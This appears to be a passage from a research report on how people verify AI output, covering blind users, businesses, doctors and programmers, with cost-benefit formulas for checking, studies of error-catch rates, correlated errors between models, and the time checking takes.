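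In these businesses, the main work was making a draft safe to send to a client, and writing it was rarely the hard part. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this "release work" and distinguish it from articulation work, which coordinates a project's tasks and people. A person can do release work alone, and does it because an outsider may challenge the result.

A partner in a Kenyan law firm would not rely on ChatGPT for legal research because there was no assurance that its knowledge of the law was current. The partner told staff to treat AI as a starting point and then go back to the statutes and government reports. The firm also had a librarian whose job, unusually, included checking with the official Gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed a law.

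A sales and marketing lead found that ChatGPT's answers seemed right, but the links it gave as sources led to pages that did not exist. The lead then had to find real sources for claims that might well have been true, in order to defend them to other people. Someone working only for themselves could have stopped once they were convinced.

A financial consultant gave three AI tools the same prompt and compared the answers. A trainer in the power industry also compared tools, keeping what they agreed on and otherwise choosing what would suit the trainees. Comparing tools can help with wording and ideas, and conflicting answers may reveal an error. Agreement is weaker evidence, because chatbots can make the same mistakes. Even so, one of the 18 students Fan and Liu interviewed treated agreement between AI responses as a form of checking. Others used evidence that did not depend on a chatbot.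 After running into made-up references, one student began asking for the link to each paper and checking that the paper existed. Another found problems by running the code the AI tool had written.

Some people in the Kenyan and Nigerian businesses didn't use AI for certain tasks. They looked up statistics on Google or industry websites, and one manager at a printing and design firm would never let AI make financial decisions alone. This avoids having to check an AI answer, but the user also gives up any time the tool might have saved.

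The power-industry trainer also warned against using AI outside one's own field, where "you cannot review it, you cannot check". A partner in a contracting and supplies business used AI to contribute to a joint proposal in an area where the partner had no deep experience, and felt that the contribution went far beyond what many experienced people had managed. Abdulhamid and colleagues point out that an interview can't settle whether the work was correct or merely well phrased. One of the Chinese students had mistaken a well-phrased answer about tax law for a correct one, and concluded that judging an AI answer depends on knowing the field.

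### When a check is worth the trouble

Most of these choices involve comparing the trouble of checking with the trouble that an undetected error would cause. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong;
- d is the chance that the check finds the error, if there is one;
- L is the loss that the user avoids by finding the error;
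- c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L.

A user who doesn't check AI output loses p × L on average, where p is the probability of an error and L is the loss it causes. A user who checks spends c on the check and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error. If the check catches an error with probability d, the average loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore has the lower average loss when p × d × L is greater than c.

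Suppose a blind person asks an app what colour a shirt is and, another time, what a medicine label says. Wearing the wrong colour would be as bad as losing ten minutes, and checking the colour with a sighted volunteer takes two. Taking the wrong medicine would mean a week of illness, or about 10,000 minutes, and checking the label with a trained agent by video call takes ten. These numbers are illustrative.

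| | Shirt colour | Medicine label |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the check finds it (d) | 90% | 95% |
| Loss avoided (L) | 10 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
| Cost of the check (c) | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Expected benefit (p × d × L) | 0.9 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Does the check pay? | No | Yes |
| Error rate above which it pays | 22% | 0.1% |

The medicine label is worth checking even though the app is ten times less likely to misread it than to get the shirt's colour wrong. The shirt would also be worth checking if the check took less time. Someone already sitting near a driver can ask about the colour in a few seconds, as one blind passenger did, which is less than the 0.9 minutes that the check is worth.

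Including d in the rule helps distinguish good checks from merely reassuring ones. Suppose the user asks the same app to read the medicine label again, and the second reading would reveal only one error in ten. If the two readings agree, the chance of an error falls from 1% to about 0.9%. The second reading is worth having if it takes only a minute, but it barely reduces the need to call the agent. The same is true of asking a second chatbot that tends to make the same mistakes. The user may mistakenly treat the weak check as a substitute for the strong one.

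The rule leaves out the loss when a check misleads someone into rejecting a right answer. Its result also depends on whose losses the user counts. Someone who ignores the harm an error would do to a client or reader will check too little, even if they get the arithmetic right.

### Learning how often a tool is wrong

Few users know p, and their impressions of it seem to depend partly on how they feel about AI. In the US survey, people who were very or extremely concerned about generative AI had about 4.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who were not concerned. People who found it very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of saying so, compared with people who did not find it useful. Kelley and colleagues adjusted these figures for use, familiarity and other attitudes. The two groups are unlikely to both be right about how often the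 same tools fail, although some people may have become concerned because they saw many errors.

The low-risk trials that blind people use, such as asking an app about shirts of a known colour, are an easy way to estimate p. The results help them judge later answers that are hard to check, so a check that isn't worthwhile for a single answer can be worthwhile for somebody who will use the tool hundreds of times.

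The number of trials a user needs before skipping checks depends on the stakes. With the numbers above, checking a shirt isn't worthwhile if the app is wrong less than 22% of the time. An app with a 22% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting twelve shirts right in a row, so twelve correct answers are fairly good evidence that the user can skip the check. For the medicine label, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the user would need roughly 2,850 correct labels in a row, more than anyone would test at home. One person's experience can therefore justify trusting an app about shirts, but not about medicine. Even for shirts, the trials are informative only if they resemble later use.

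### What blind users take into account

For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind users of chatbots and Be My AI between January and March 2024. The researchers identified four factors in users' decisions to check output: the context, the stakes, how easily the output could be verified and how believable it seemed.

Context is what the answer is for. Participants were more likely to check an answer for medical, financial, professional or public use than one for personal use. Stakes can differ within the same context. On a food label, an error about allergens or the expiry date matters more than one about heating time. Verifiability is how easily the user can check the answer, and believability is whether it seems right.

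Context and stakes both affect L in the rule. Verifiability covers both c and d, but it's useful to separate them because an easy check, such as asking the same app again, may reveal little. The effort of checking also differs between users. Adnin and Das note that even a text answer can take a blind person more effort to check, because copying and pasting between apps poses accessibility problems.

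Adnin and Das point out that the factors can conflict. A user may check a believable answer because a lot is at stake, or accept a slightly doubtful one because no sighted person is available. Both choices are consistent with the rule, since a large L can make up for a small p, and a high c can make it reasonable to accept some doubt.

Believability fits the rule less well. It stands in for p, but what made an answer believable often had little to do with whether it was right. Even some participants who were more sceptical about AI tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because they were so detailed. One participant saw no need to check facts when a chatbot cited a journal for them, though Adnin and Das cite research showing that such references are often inaccurate or do not support the claim.

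Some participants thought ChatGPT was right about 90% of the time, at least on general points, and one said 99.999%. Anyone who applied the higher figure to the medicine label above would not think even a ten-second check worthwhile.

One participant used Be My AI to write image descriptions for other people who use screen readers, and asked a sighted person to check them first to avoid spreading misinformation. This is much like the release work in Kenya and Nigeria, except that the user was protecting readers rather than a business.

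### Making checks easier in a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check AI output more when checking is easier, which interviews can't show. Its five online experiments involved 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

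The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes, from 10 × 10 squares to 50 × 50. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the others also saw its suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Before the test, everyone practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether their answer was correct, so they could try it out at low risk.

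Among people who saw only the exit, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the rule would predict, since checking a suggestion meant solving the maze. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones, where tracing a route is far less work than finding one. This may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't help. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully.

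In later experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the explanation was to use and how much people could earn. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", are harder to check against a maze than a highlighted line. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when accuracy paid better. In the rule's terms, people checked more when c was lower or L was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, based on how much effort checking takes and what people gain from it, rather than an inevitable weakness of human thinking.

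However, the mazes were unusually easy to check in one respect, because anyone who followed a wrong route to the end would reach a wall. For a careful person, d was therefore close to 1. A chatbot's explanation for a wrong answer may contain no such obvious sign of error and can still reassure people, as it did most of the blind spreadsheet users whom Perera and colleagues observed.

### Checking only what looks wrong

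In the US survey, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This can save time by focusing on odd answers, which are more likely to be wrong than answers that fit what the user knows. But Kelley and colleagues warn that it may cause problems if people skip checking answers whose only errors are hard to detect.

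Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong. Four of the wrong answers sound odd and six sound plausible. Another six answers sound odd but are right. A user who checks only the odd ones will make ten checks. Even if every check works perfectly, they will find only four errors and rely on the other six wrong answers, because they never check answers that sound plausible.

This user may also get the wrong idea of p. If they find four errors in 100 answers, they could conclude that the chatbot is wrong 4% of the time when the true figure is 10%. They will then think fewer checks are worthwhile, and so find even fewer errors. Some of the people who told researchers that experience had taught them to trust AI may have come to trust it this way. The problem could get worse as models improve. If a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes but just as many plausible ones, a user who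 checks only suspicious answers may think that the mistakes have almost stopped.

Adnin and Das give an example of what users can and can't find by questioning details that seem suspicious. They sent participants a photograph of a man walking a dog, which Be My AI described as a Rottweiler and a guide dog. Three people doubted the breed, one of them because Rottweilers aren't generally used as guide dogs. Another asked for proof that it was a guide dog, and the app replied that it had assumed so because of the white cane. The reply was useful because nothing about the dog itself showed that it was a guide dog. But the description also put the cane and the leash in the wrong hands. A listener would have no particular reason to ask about this, since a cane in the left hand sounds no stranger than one in the right.

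Where a mistake would be serious, the user can avoid this problem by checking every answer. For less important uses, they could check one answer in twenty at random. This would give a fairer estimate of p, because it would include plausible answers as well as odd ones. It would also take some discipline, since most checks would find nothing wrong with answers the user had no reason to doubt.

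## How many errors do users' checks catch?

To measure how many errors users miss, researchers have to give them AI output with known errors. In these studies, people have usually caught half of the errors or fewer, and have often felt sure of the wrong answers they accepted. The share they catch depends greatly on what they can check the output against.

### Fifteen groceries

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested 12 blind and low-vision people aged 32 to 70 in their own homes. Three were totally blind, five could perceive some light, and four were legally blind with some remaining sight. The researchers delivered 15 grocery items and an iPhone, and watched over Zoom through a camera in smart glasses. Some items felt much alike, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water.

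An experimenter first went through the list of items. Participants then picked one at random, photographed it and heard a label from URCam, an app built for the study. URCam responded "Don't know" when its confidence in its best guess was below 40%, or when its confidence was spread too evenly over several guesses, and the participant then took more photographs until it gave a label. Participants judged whether the label was right and how certain they were. After all 15 items, they went through them again in a different order.

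URCam's labels were right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong labels and rejected fewer than one correct label each in 30 trials. Based on these averages, about 86% of the labels they accepted were right, compared with 76% of all labels.

Participants were almost as confident about the wrong labels they accepted as about the correct ones. They were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct labels they accepted and about 84% of the wrong ones, so someone who rechecks only when they feel unsure would leave most of the missed errors unchecked. Participants were less confident when they rejected a label. They were certain or very certain about 76% of the errors they caught and 40% of the correct labels they rejected. Judgements that participants were very certain about took 3.9 seconds on average, and the others took about eight.

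In the second round, the average time for a judgement fell from 6.75 seconds to 4.22, but participants did not catch more errors. The share caught went from 51% to 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hong and Kacorri describe no step in which participants were told which labels had been right, so participants had little to learn from except contradictions, which show that at least one label is wrong but not which one. One participant noticed a mistake only on reaching the second can of LaCroix, because the app had called both cans apricot. Another heard different labels for the same item in the two rounds and became unsure whether to trust either.

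The 49% depends on the choice of groceries as well as the participants' skill. One man could easily tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because broth is more liquid, but a can of apricots feels the same as a can of mangoes. The participants would probably have caught more errors with 15 quite different objects, and fewer with 15 cans of soup.

There are other reasons not to treat "half" as a general rule. The sample was only twelve people, and the share of errors they caught varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. URCam used InceptionV3, an older image-recognition model, adapted to recognise these 15 items. A current app would probably make fewer mistakes with a can of Coke, but it might also describe the table, the lighting and the writing on the can, and get any of these wrong. Hong and Kacorri suggest that errors in such long descriptions may be harder to detect.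 The participants also knew that they were looking for errors and had to judge every label. In their own kitchens they wouldn't have to do that, but they would know what they had bought.

Users have missed similar shares of errors in other tasks. Perera and colleagues observed blind spreadsheet users, who missed about half of the errors in visual tasks such as making charts. Hong and Kacorri also cite a speech recognition study in which blind and sighted participants overlooked more than half of the errors when they had no visual cues.

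### People who say they never check

Hong and Kacorri had interviewed the same 12 people before the grocery task. Between them, they regularly used eight apps, making 20 person-app pairs. In nine pairs, the person said they never verified the app's output. One man explained that if Seeing AI "says it's a $5 bill, I believe it".

Some of these people said they had no need to verify because errors were easy to notice. One woman who said she never verified two of her apps knew the typical patterns in their misreadings and could work out the right numbers. By this report's definition, that is verification, even if she wouldn't have called it that. The nine pairs therefore probably overstate how often people did nothing to check the output.

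The belief that errors are easy to notice is harder to defend. In half of the 20 pairs, people disagreed that misrecognitions were difficult to identify. After the grocery task, eight of the 12 participants still disagreed that finding the errors had been hard, although participants had missed about half of them on average. The mistake is understandable, because people remember the errors they spotted, and those were easy to spot. In six of the 20 pairs, people said they had never encountered an error, but Hong and Kacorri warn that they may have missed some. Sighted people had told one woman about errors she had missed.

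### Doctors, puzzles and persuasive chatbots

Sighted people with professional training can do worse. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how doctors handle the messages that patients send through a clinic's website. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies went out.

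According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which means 25% to 35% succeeded. Some of the others may have noticed a problem without fixing it properly, but that would make no difference to the patient. Four errors are too few to give a general rate for doctors, but the participants had relevant expertise and were doing a familiar task.

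*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the participant must work out what the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Anyone who suspects a mistake can check the answer by adding the two prices.

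Participants in Shaw and Nave's study could consult a chatbot that the researchers had modified to give wrong answers about half of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026). Orland reports that people accepted its faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. Gizmodo reports that people who used the chatbot rated their confidence 11.7% higher than people who didn't. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The people most prone to it trusted AI more and had less appetite for effortful thinking.

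In the third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. The same participants got both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback separately. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that over the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong, or right half of the time. After each conversation, participants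 could change their answer and then learned which one was correct. In the second experiment, they did not learn the correct answer.

Feedback helped people tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one. Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers regard the two as equally persuasive. This fits the second round of the grocery task. People do not learn when a tool is wrong by using it repeatedly unless they also get feedback from another source.

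These participants had little to check answers against, because Jones and colleagues told them not to look anything up and had chosen questions that people find difficult. In an earlier trial of the questions, students got 47% right, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore shows how well people can judge an answer from the argument for it, not how well they would do with a textbook. A chatbot's good record can also mislead people. In one conversation, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded a participant to abandon a correct answer.

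Someone who cannot check an answer can decline to rely on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is incentivized* (2026) includes a study in which 310 people in the United States answered six questions. Some participants could consult an AI, and all could decline to answer. If the result stated in the paper's title carries over to daily life, an AI answer may make people less likely to put a question aside until they can ask somebody.

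### Reviews that catch most errors

People do much better in some settings. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The result may not carry over to AI-drafted replies, because these were transcription errors rather than claims invented by a language model. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who was in the room may remember what the patient said. Reviewers have neither of these clues when a fluent reply contains a wrong statement.

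Even in clinical notes, the review found that omissions may be especially hard to spot, as they are for blind users of reading apps.

A check can also work better for one statement in an answer than for another. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, gave 14 blind and low-vision people a map to explore with a finger on a laptop's trackpad. The trackpad vibrated when the finger entered a place, and a chatbot answered questions about it. If the chatbot gave a direction to a building, participants could move a finger that way and feel whether the building was there. They couldn't check a statement about what a place served this way, so they suggested phoning, finding a second source or relying on what they already knew. A single catch rate for the chatbot would not show this difference.

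### When two apps agree

Many people check one AI tool with another. Nine of the 12 blind spreadsheet users did so, and so did a financial consultant in the study of African businesses. Agreement between the tools is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they make the same mistakes.

Suppose two apps are each right 90% of the time, and a user asks both about 1,000 items. If their errors are independent, both apps are right on 810 items and both are wrong on 10. If half of those 10 pairs of wrong answers match, the apps agree on 815 items and are wrong on five of them, or about 0.6%.

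Now suppose the errors are correlated. On the 100 items that the first app gets wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer 60 times, the right answer 30 times and a different wrong answer 10 times. The second app gets 900 items right overall, so 870 of those must be items that the first app also got right. The apps therefore agree on 930 items, and 60 of those shared answers, or about 6.5%, are wrong.

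| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both apps right | 810 | 870 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 5 | 60 |
| Apps agree | 815 | 930 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| First app's errors that the comparison exposes | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

A user who relied on the first app alone would be wrong 10% of the time. Agreement between independent apps nearly removes that risk, while agreement between the correlated apps removes only about a third of it. The share of errors caught, which is d in the rule for when a check is worthwhile, falls from 95% with independent apps to 40% with correlated ones, assuming the user can settle every disagreement correctly.

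The correlated apps also seem more reassuring because they agree more often. Their disagreements are still worth attention, since the first app is wrong about 40 of the 70 items they disagree on.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions to measure how much the models share their errors. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

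Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for users who check one tool against another, since they would naturally pick two good ones.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it isn't comparable to the 60% in the example, where the wrong answers match in 86% of such cases (60 out of 70). Among questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, Kim and colleagues found that the models shared a wrong answer about 24% of the time. If two apps were each right 90% of the time and overlapped to this extent, about 3.8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. This is a rough calculation from averages over many pairs of models. The result is lower than the 6.5% in the example, but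 still about six times the figure for independent errors.

Newer models' errors may overlap more. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is for groups of models rather than pairs, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 86% in the example, but it suggests that the example is plausible.

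Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote of all 15 models. It was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. They attribute the gap to correlated errors, but some of it must also come from giving an equal vote to weak models, the worst of which scored 58%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the right answer was usually available to someone who could tell which model to trust.

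*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) covers far fewer questions but also examines confidence. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different companies, both got 15 of its science questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. Chance would have produced about five matches. Each model also tended to repeat its shared wrong answers when asked again, so a user who asked each model several times would have found both consistent.

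Chatbots' errors overlap similarly in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A user checking a chatbot's forecast may therefore gain more from asking a person than from asking a second chatbot, even if the person is a worse forecaster.

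Choosing a less similar model can help too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers is better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with freely downloadable weights. But the downloadable models were less accurate on that test, and adding more independent judges did not always give the most accurate majority vote. A user who pairs dissimilar models will probably see more disagreements, and will have to resolve them another way.

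All of these measurements come from text. Two apps that describe the same photograph can also fail together because glare or a finger over the lens affects both. Taking a new photograph for the second app removes that cause, but not mistakes that both models would make even with a perfect picture.

### Blaming the photograph

Users who notice an error may still draw the wrong lesson from it, for example by blaming their own photography for the model's mistake. Sakib and colleagues call this a self-blame bias and observed it when little was at stake. One participant, however, blamed the model, which they knew had previously made up things that weren't there.

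Blind users have good reason to suspect their photographs. Nine of the 12 people whom Hong and Kacorri interviewed found it hard to get things in the frame. URCam responded "Don't know" 216 times during the grocery task, and participants usually turned the item to show another side, or moved the camera or the background. These were sensible ways to get a better picture, though none of the participants had expertise in machine learning. "Don't know" at least prompts the user to try again, whereas a confident wrong label doesn't show whether the picture or the model is at fault. A user who takes a new picture and hears the same label may treat the repetition as confirmation.

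Self-blame can also lead users to underestimate how often an app is wrong. Suppose an app makes ten errors in 100 answers. A user who catches half of them, as people did on average in the grocery task, and blames three of those five on the camera would put the app's error rate at 2%. Unless the user's photographs are going to improve, all ten errors should count in deciding whether to check the next answer, because a misread medicine label is just as dangerous if glare caused the error.

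The cause of an error matters for deciding what to do next, and users can sometimes test for it. They can photograph a familiar item in the same place, under the same light and from the same distance. If the app identifies several familiar items correctly, the lighting and distance are probably good enough, and the model is more likely to be the cause. People may not think this extra work is worthwhile for a can of soup. Liu and colleagues cite a study that asked visually impaired people how they would react to an error by a navigation aid. Some said they would put the device away without deciding whether it was at fault.

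## How much time does checking take?

How long checking takes depends on the task and on what a researcher counts as checking. In the two studies that recorded people at work, both of programmers, checking and correcting AI output took about 9% to 34% of working time. Whether people still save time overall depends largely on how long the job would have taken them without AI.

### From apparent savings to net savings

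Suppose someone takes 60 minutes to write a report by hand. With an AI tool, they have a draft in 20 minutes and check it in 15. If 30% of drafts then need a 20-minute repair, repairs add an average of six minutes per report. The average saving is therefore 19 minutes, compared with 40 if checking and repairs are left out.

In general, the net saving is

H − (G + C + r × R)

where

- H is the time the task takes by hand;
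- G is the time it takes to get a draft from the AI tool;
- C is the time spent checking the draft;
- r is the share of drafts that need a repair;
- R is the time a repair takes.

The table gives the point at which each time would wipe out the saving if the others stayed the same.

| | In the example | AI saves nothing at |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand (H) | 60 minutes | 41 minutes or less |
| Drafting with AI (G) | 20 minutes | 39 minutes or more |
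| Checking (C) | 15 minutes | 34 minutes or more |
| One repair (R) | 20 minutes | 83 minutes or more |

The time needed to write the report by hand varies most obviously from person to person. An expert who can write it in 35 minutes loses six minutes by using the same tool just as carefully. The share of drafts that need a repair matters less here, because a user who takes 60 minutes by hand would still save five minutes even if every draft needed one. But if that user has to start again by hand whenever a draft is bad, using AI takes longer on average than writing by hand once more than 42% of drafts are bad.

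Several small changes can also add up to a loss. If checking takes 25 minutes instead of 15, and 40% of drafts need a 40-minute repair, the user loses a minute on average. Any one of these changes alone would still leave a saving of at least nine minutes.

This calculation assumes that the user repairs a draft once and stops. A careful user would check the repaired version too. If the second check takes another 15 minutes, and 30% of repaired versions need a further repair, the average time with AI rises from 41 minutes to 50 and the saving falls to 10 minutes.

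It also leaves out errors that the check misses. If the check finds only half of the faulty drafts, then for every draft the user repairs, another goes out with an error in it. The 19-minute saving disappears if each of those errors later takes up more than about 63 minutes of somebody's time. Reports written by hand contain errors too, so only the extra ones should count against AI.

On the other hand, a user may be able to do something else while the tool works. If ten of the 20 drafting minutes are waiting time they can use, the saving rises from 19 minutes to 29.

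*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how human effort changes with the size of a task. In this model, effort stays roughly constant for routine work that software can test automatically, but grows in proportion to the task when a person has to review the output, as with a standard report. Novel work also requires the user to specify what they want, and automatic tests don't remove that effort.

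This theoretical model helps with reading the percentages below, because it shows that users can spend a large share of their time on checking and repairs and still save a lot of time. A report ten times as long would take 600 minutes by hand. If the AI tool still drafts it in 20 minutes, but checking and repairs take ten times as long, the user spends 230 minutes and saves 370. Checking and repairs then make up 91% of the time spent, compared with 51% for the short report.

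### Recordings of programmers

The most detailed observation of checking comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 21 programmers completed short tasks, averaging 12 minutes, with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code whenever the programmer paused. Straight afterwards, the programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled 3,137 segments according to what they had been doing.

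The programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 34.3% on verifying and editing them combined. They spent 14% writing new code. The share spent on verifying varied a lot between programmers, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion. Some accepted code so that they could read it with syntax highlighting, or because the next line would show whether it made sense. Mozannar and colleagues found that when programmers accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, they spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking it before accepting it and 15.2 seconds in total, including the time afterwards. Programmers edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

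Seventeen of the 21 programmers agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster. The study can't show whether they were right, because nobody did the tasks without Copilot. Eleven of them had never used it before, and may have needed more time to judge its suggestions than regular users would.

### METR's trials

Three years later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a trial with a comparison group, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

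Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

Checking accounted for some of the extra time. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code changes the AI suggested, and often read and tested a change before rejecting it. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all said they had to modify it. In the 44 recorded tasks that allowed AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

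However, reviewing and cleaning up AI output can't explain the whole slowdown. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this work would take 9% of the 119 minutes, or about 11 minutes. The task would still take 108 minutes without that work. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. The 9% probably leaves out some checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately, and some of the code that developers tested came from the AI.

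The result is weak evidence about current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

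METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. The experiment therefore probably missed the largest savings. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fits this explanation, as it estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

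In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a tool that can carry out programming tasks by itself. METR used a language model to estimate, from summaries of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. For the seven staff members, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as they had actually spent.

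The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because staff used AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, they would have skipped the equivalent of three and a half without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a similar point about its own estimates for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex. If nobody would have done a task by hand, AI did not really save the time that H represents in the formula.

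The method may also undercount checking. METR estimated the time people spent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message to the AI. Someone who read the resulting code for half an hour without typing could appear to have spent no time on it.

### What researchers' surveys can add

Programmers are a special case because software can test much of what they produce. For other jobs, most of the figures come from surveys, and people can badly misjudge how long their own work takes, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

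*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), an academic survey, asked people how AI had changed the time their tasks took and the amount they produced. They reported substantial time savings, but there was almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and additional output. Accounting for occupation and industry made no difference.

The survey shows that the time a worker reports saving is a poor guide to how much more they get done. It doesn't show that checking used up the saved time, because a worker who saves two hours might spend them checking the draft, improving it, starting something else or going home.

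Average checking times are also hard to interpret, because they combine people who check with people who don't. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes research by Lockey and Gillespie (2025) in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. An average of 15 minutes could mean that everybody checks for 15 minutes, or that half check for 30 and the rest not at all. In the second case, a manager who allowed 15 minutes per draft might give the people who check only half the time they need.

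Administrative records would avoid the problem of memory, but employers' records rarely separate checking from the rest of a task.

### The "AI tax" and "botsitting"

In 2026 several companies published estimates of how much of the time saved by AI is spent fixing its output. The best known is probably Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, which puts this share, the "AI tax", at 37%. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, had Hanover Research survey 3,200 people in November 2025. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 150 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, and half were managers at director level or above.

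Respondents estimated how much time AI saved them each week and how much time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output they received from other people. Workday divided the second total by the first. The result therefore leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting what they generate themselves. Yet Workday's press release (2026) describes the lost time as including "double-checking outputs from generic tools".

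Workday's report is also inconsistent about how carefully people check. It first says that 77% of a group of heavy users check AI output more rigorously than human work, and later that 77% check it with the same or more rigour. These are different findings, because someone who checks both equally carefully would count only in the second.

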